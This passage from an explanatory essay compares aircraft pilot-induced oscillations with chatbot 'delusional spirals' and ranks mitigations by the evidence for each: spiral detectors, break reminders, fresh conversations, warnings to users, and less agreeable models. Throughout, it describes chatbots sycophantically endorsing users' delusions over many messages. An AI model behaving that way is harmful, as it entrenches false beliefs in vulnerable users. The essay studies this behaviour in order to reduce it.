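In a flight test described in Johnson's *Suppression of Pilot-Induced Oscillation (PIO)* (2002), ROVER had the opposite problem, and most of its errors were false alarms. It agreed with the pilots 72 percent of the time. Adjusting the thresholds afterwards raised the agreement to 82 percent, but it would probably be lower on new flights because the engineers chose those thresholds using the same data. When ROVER detected an oscillation, it switched on a filter that weakened the pilot's commands near the oscillation's frequency. Johnson concludes that this filter was pivotal in suppressing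 oscillations.

### Detecting a spiral in a chat

A detector for delusional spirals would have to track whether the user is becoming more certain of a belief, whether the chatbot is endorsing it more often, and whether either of them still expresses doubt. It could not measure a frequency, because a runaway does not oscillate.

Moore and colleagues suggest adding filters that flag potentially harmful conversations, according to Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026). They acknowledge that privacy concerns could be an obstacle. The article gives no error rates for such a filter, but the language model that labelled the chat logs made many errors, which is a rough guide to how accurate a filter might be.

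Those errors came from logs in which delusions were common. Delusions are rare in ordinary use, so false alarms would be a much bigger problem there. Suppose 0.07 percent of users are affected, which is OpenAI's estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose a detector finds 80 percent of them, the share of users' delusional messages that the labelling model found, and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 560 people and wrongly flag about 10,000, so about one alarm in nineteen would be right. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 1,800 unaffected people.

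A chatbot detector has an advantage over ROVER because it has more time. Spirals usually develop over days or weeks, so the detector could wait for a consistent pattern across many messages before raising an alarm. This should reduce false alarms, but the company would have to keep and analyse more of a user's most private conversations.

The Shuttle's filter was an imperfect detector, but its false alarms did little harm because they only made the stick slightly less responsive. A chatbot company could likewise respond to an uncertain alarm by making the chatbot less agreeable and more willing to raise other explanations. Contacting a relative or the police would require much stronger evidence, since a false alarm could frighten people and discourage them from seeking help.

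A hidden response would be harder to justify in a chatbot than in the Shuttle. NASA's pilots were professionals flying an aircraft with a documented control system. A user who discovered that a chatbot had secretly become more sceptical might trust it less, and a paranoid user might take the change as proof of a conspiracy. Companies could reduce this risk by telling users in advance that the chatbot sometimes does this.

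### Leaving the conversation

A stable aircraft settles when the pilot releases the stick, but pausing a chat doesn't have the same effect, because all of the chatbot's earlier endorsements remain in the conversation. When the user comes back, they can influence the next reply just as strongly as before.

A break can therefore help only the user's side of the loop, by giving them time to sleep, talk to other people or think of objections. Clearing the chatbot's side requires a new conversation, preferably with memory turned off. Doing both, with the break first, is probably best.

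The evidence for this comes mainly from individual cases. For example, one person who had spiralled with a home-built assistant recovered after an interruption and sleep, and Allan Brooks recovered with help from a different chatbot. Both cases fit the explanation, but we don't know how many people took a break or started a new chat and kept spiralling.

Some companies and governments have adopted break reminders anyway. OpenAI introduced them for long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours of continuous use to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

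New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers AI companion users of any age. Companies must tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start and then at least every three hours. The law doesn't require companies to suggest a break.

The median conversation in the delusion logs had 14 messages, so most conversations probably ended before a three-hour reminder would have appeared. Reminders would reach the longest conversations, which may be the most dangerous, but by then the chatbot could have endorsed the delusion many times. Telling users that a chatbot isn't human may also do little for those who believe it is a conscious machine.

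Researchers could test these ideas in a trial that randomly assigns heavy users to receive no prompt, a break reminder, or an offer to continue in a fresh conversation. They could measure how long people stayed away and how often the chatbot endorsed unlikely claims after they returned. Comparing the last two groups would show whether clearing the conversation has any benefit beyond that of a pause.

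Ending a chat abruptly could be dangerous for someone in distress, as letting go of the stick can be for a pilot just above the runway. A user who has been discussing suicide may have nobody else to talk to at that moment. Some users in the delusion logs had become romantically attached to their chatbots, so losing contact could feel like a bereavement. Anthropic lets some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, but has told them not to do so when a user may be at risk of harming themselves or others.

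The C-17's co-pilot is a better example for these cases than a pilot who lets go. The co-pilot counteracted the pilot's movements while both stayed at the controls. A chatbot could similarly stop supporting the delusion but keep talking and help the user contact a person. Stanford HAI reports that chatbots lack ways to slow a spiralling conversation or direct an unstable person towards help.

### Warnings that don't reach people

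The A320's oscillation at Washington in 1995 happened after Airbus had developed a fix. About ten other A320s had had similar incidents, all while landing in gusty winds with the flaps partly extended. Airbus first advised crews to extend the flaps fully in turbulence whenever possible. It then produced the software change, which made the aircraft less sensitive to the sidestick.

Northwest Airlines, which operated the aircraft, had not installed the new software, and its pilots didn't know about the advice on flaps. Airbus had sent the information to many airlines but didn't make clear in its service bulletin how much the software improved handling. Neither the French nor the American regulator had made the change compulsory. Some airlines, especially in Europe, had installed the software and passed on the advice. Northwest installed it after the incident, and it later became mandatory.

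The National Research Council notes that government agencies often don't look closely at incidents without injuries or damage. A known problem can then remain unresolved until there are several incidents or a serious accident.

As in aviation, a chatbot can reach its users through a chain of companies. A developer may fix a sycophantic model, but a company that built an app on the old version may keep using that version, perhaps because customers like how it talks. The app's users would have no easy way to find out. The developer should therefore issue a clear notice explaining what the old model did wrong, how much the new one improves on it, and which users are most at risk. A deadline for retiring the old version would be more reliable.

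Warning users directly is easy, and it made catastrophic spirals rare in Chandra and colleagues' simulations of perfectly rational users. But Brooks and Eugene Torres kept spiralling after they became suspicious, so a general warning is unlikely to be enough for someone already convinced.

Pilots can sometimes avoid oscillations through better technique. Klyde and Mitchell describe a simulator study in which seven pilots flew the unstable aircraft with the slow elevator. Six had growing oscillations, but the seventh avoided them on both flights by correcting more gently. Users might similarly learn to ask a chatbot for the best arguments against their idea, or to put the question to a new chat without revealing which answer they prefer. But a manufacturer can't make an aircraft safe by relying on every pilot to use good technique.

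A warning may work better if it appears while the problem is developing. Doubling the Shuttle's stick force made pilots more aware of the kind of movements that lead to a PIO as they made them. A chatbot app could show how many times in a row the chatbot had agreed with the user, or alert the user when the chatbot had mentioned no evidence against a claim. These warnings are untested, and some users might read a long run of agreement as confirmation that they were right.

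### Ranking the measures by evidence

The table ranks the measures by how much evidence suggests they would reduce delusional spirals in chatbots. Evidence of success in aviation gets less weight because most of it concerns oscillations.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence from chatbots | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower the gain | A newer model endorsed far fewer delusions than an older one in the same conversations | The test measured replies, not users' beliefs |
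| 2 | Limit how far the chatbot can drift | Experiments on open models made them less likely to leave their normal persona | A chatbot can be sycophantic without drifting |
| 3 | Warn users | Informed users rarely spiralled in simulations | Two real users kept spiralling after they became suspicious |
| 4 | Leave the conversation | A few individual recoveries | Nobody knows how often it fails |
| 5 | Detect spirals and intervene | Language models can label delusional messages, with many errors | False alarms and loss of privacy |

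The gap between the second and third measures is the largest because the first two changed the behaviour of real models in experiments, while the evidence for warnings comes from simulated users. The order of the last three is uncertain, and one good trial could move fresh conversations up to second place.

A developer that could adopt only one measure should train the chatbot to agree less and test it with very insistent users. Limits on drift would be a sensible addition, since they could still work when a user has pushed the chatbot outside the situations it was trained for. Klyde notes that every generation of aircraft designers has had to deal with PIOs again, so chatbot developers should expect to repeat this work with each new model.
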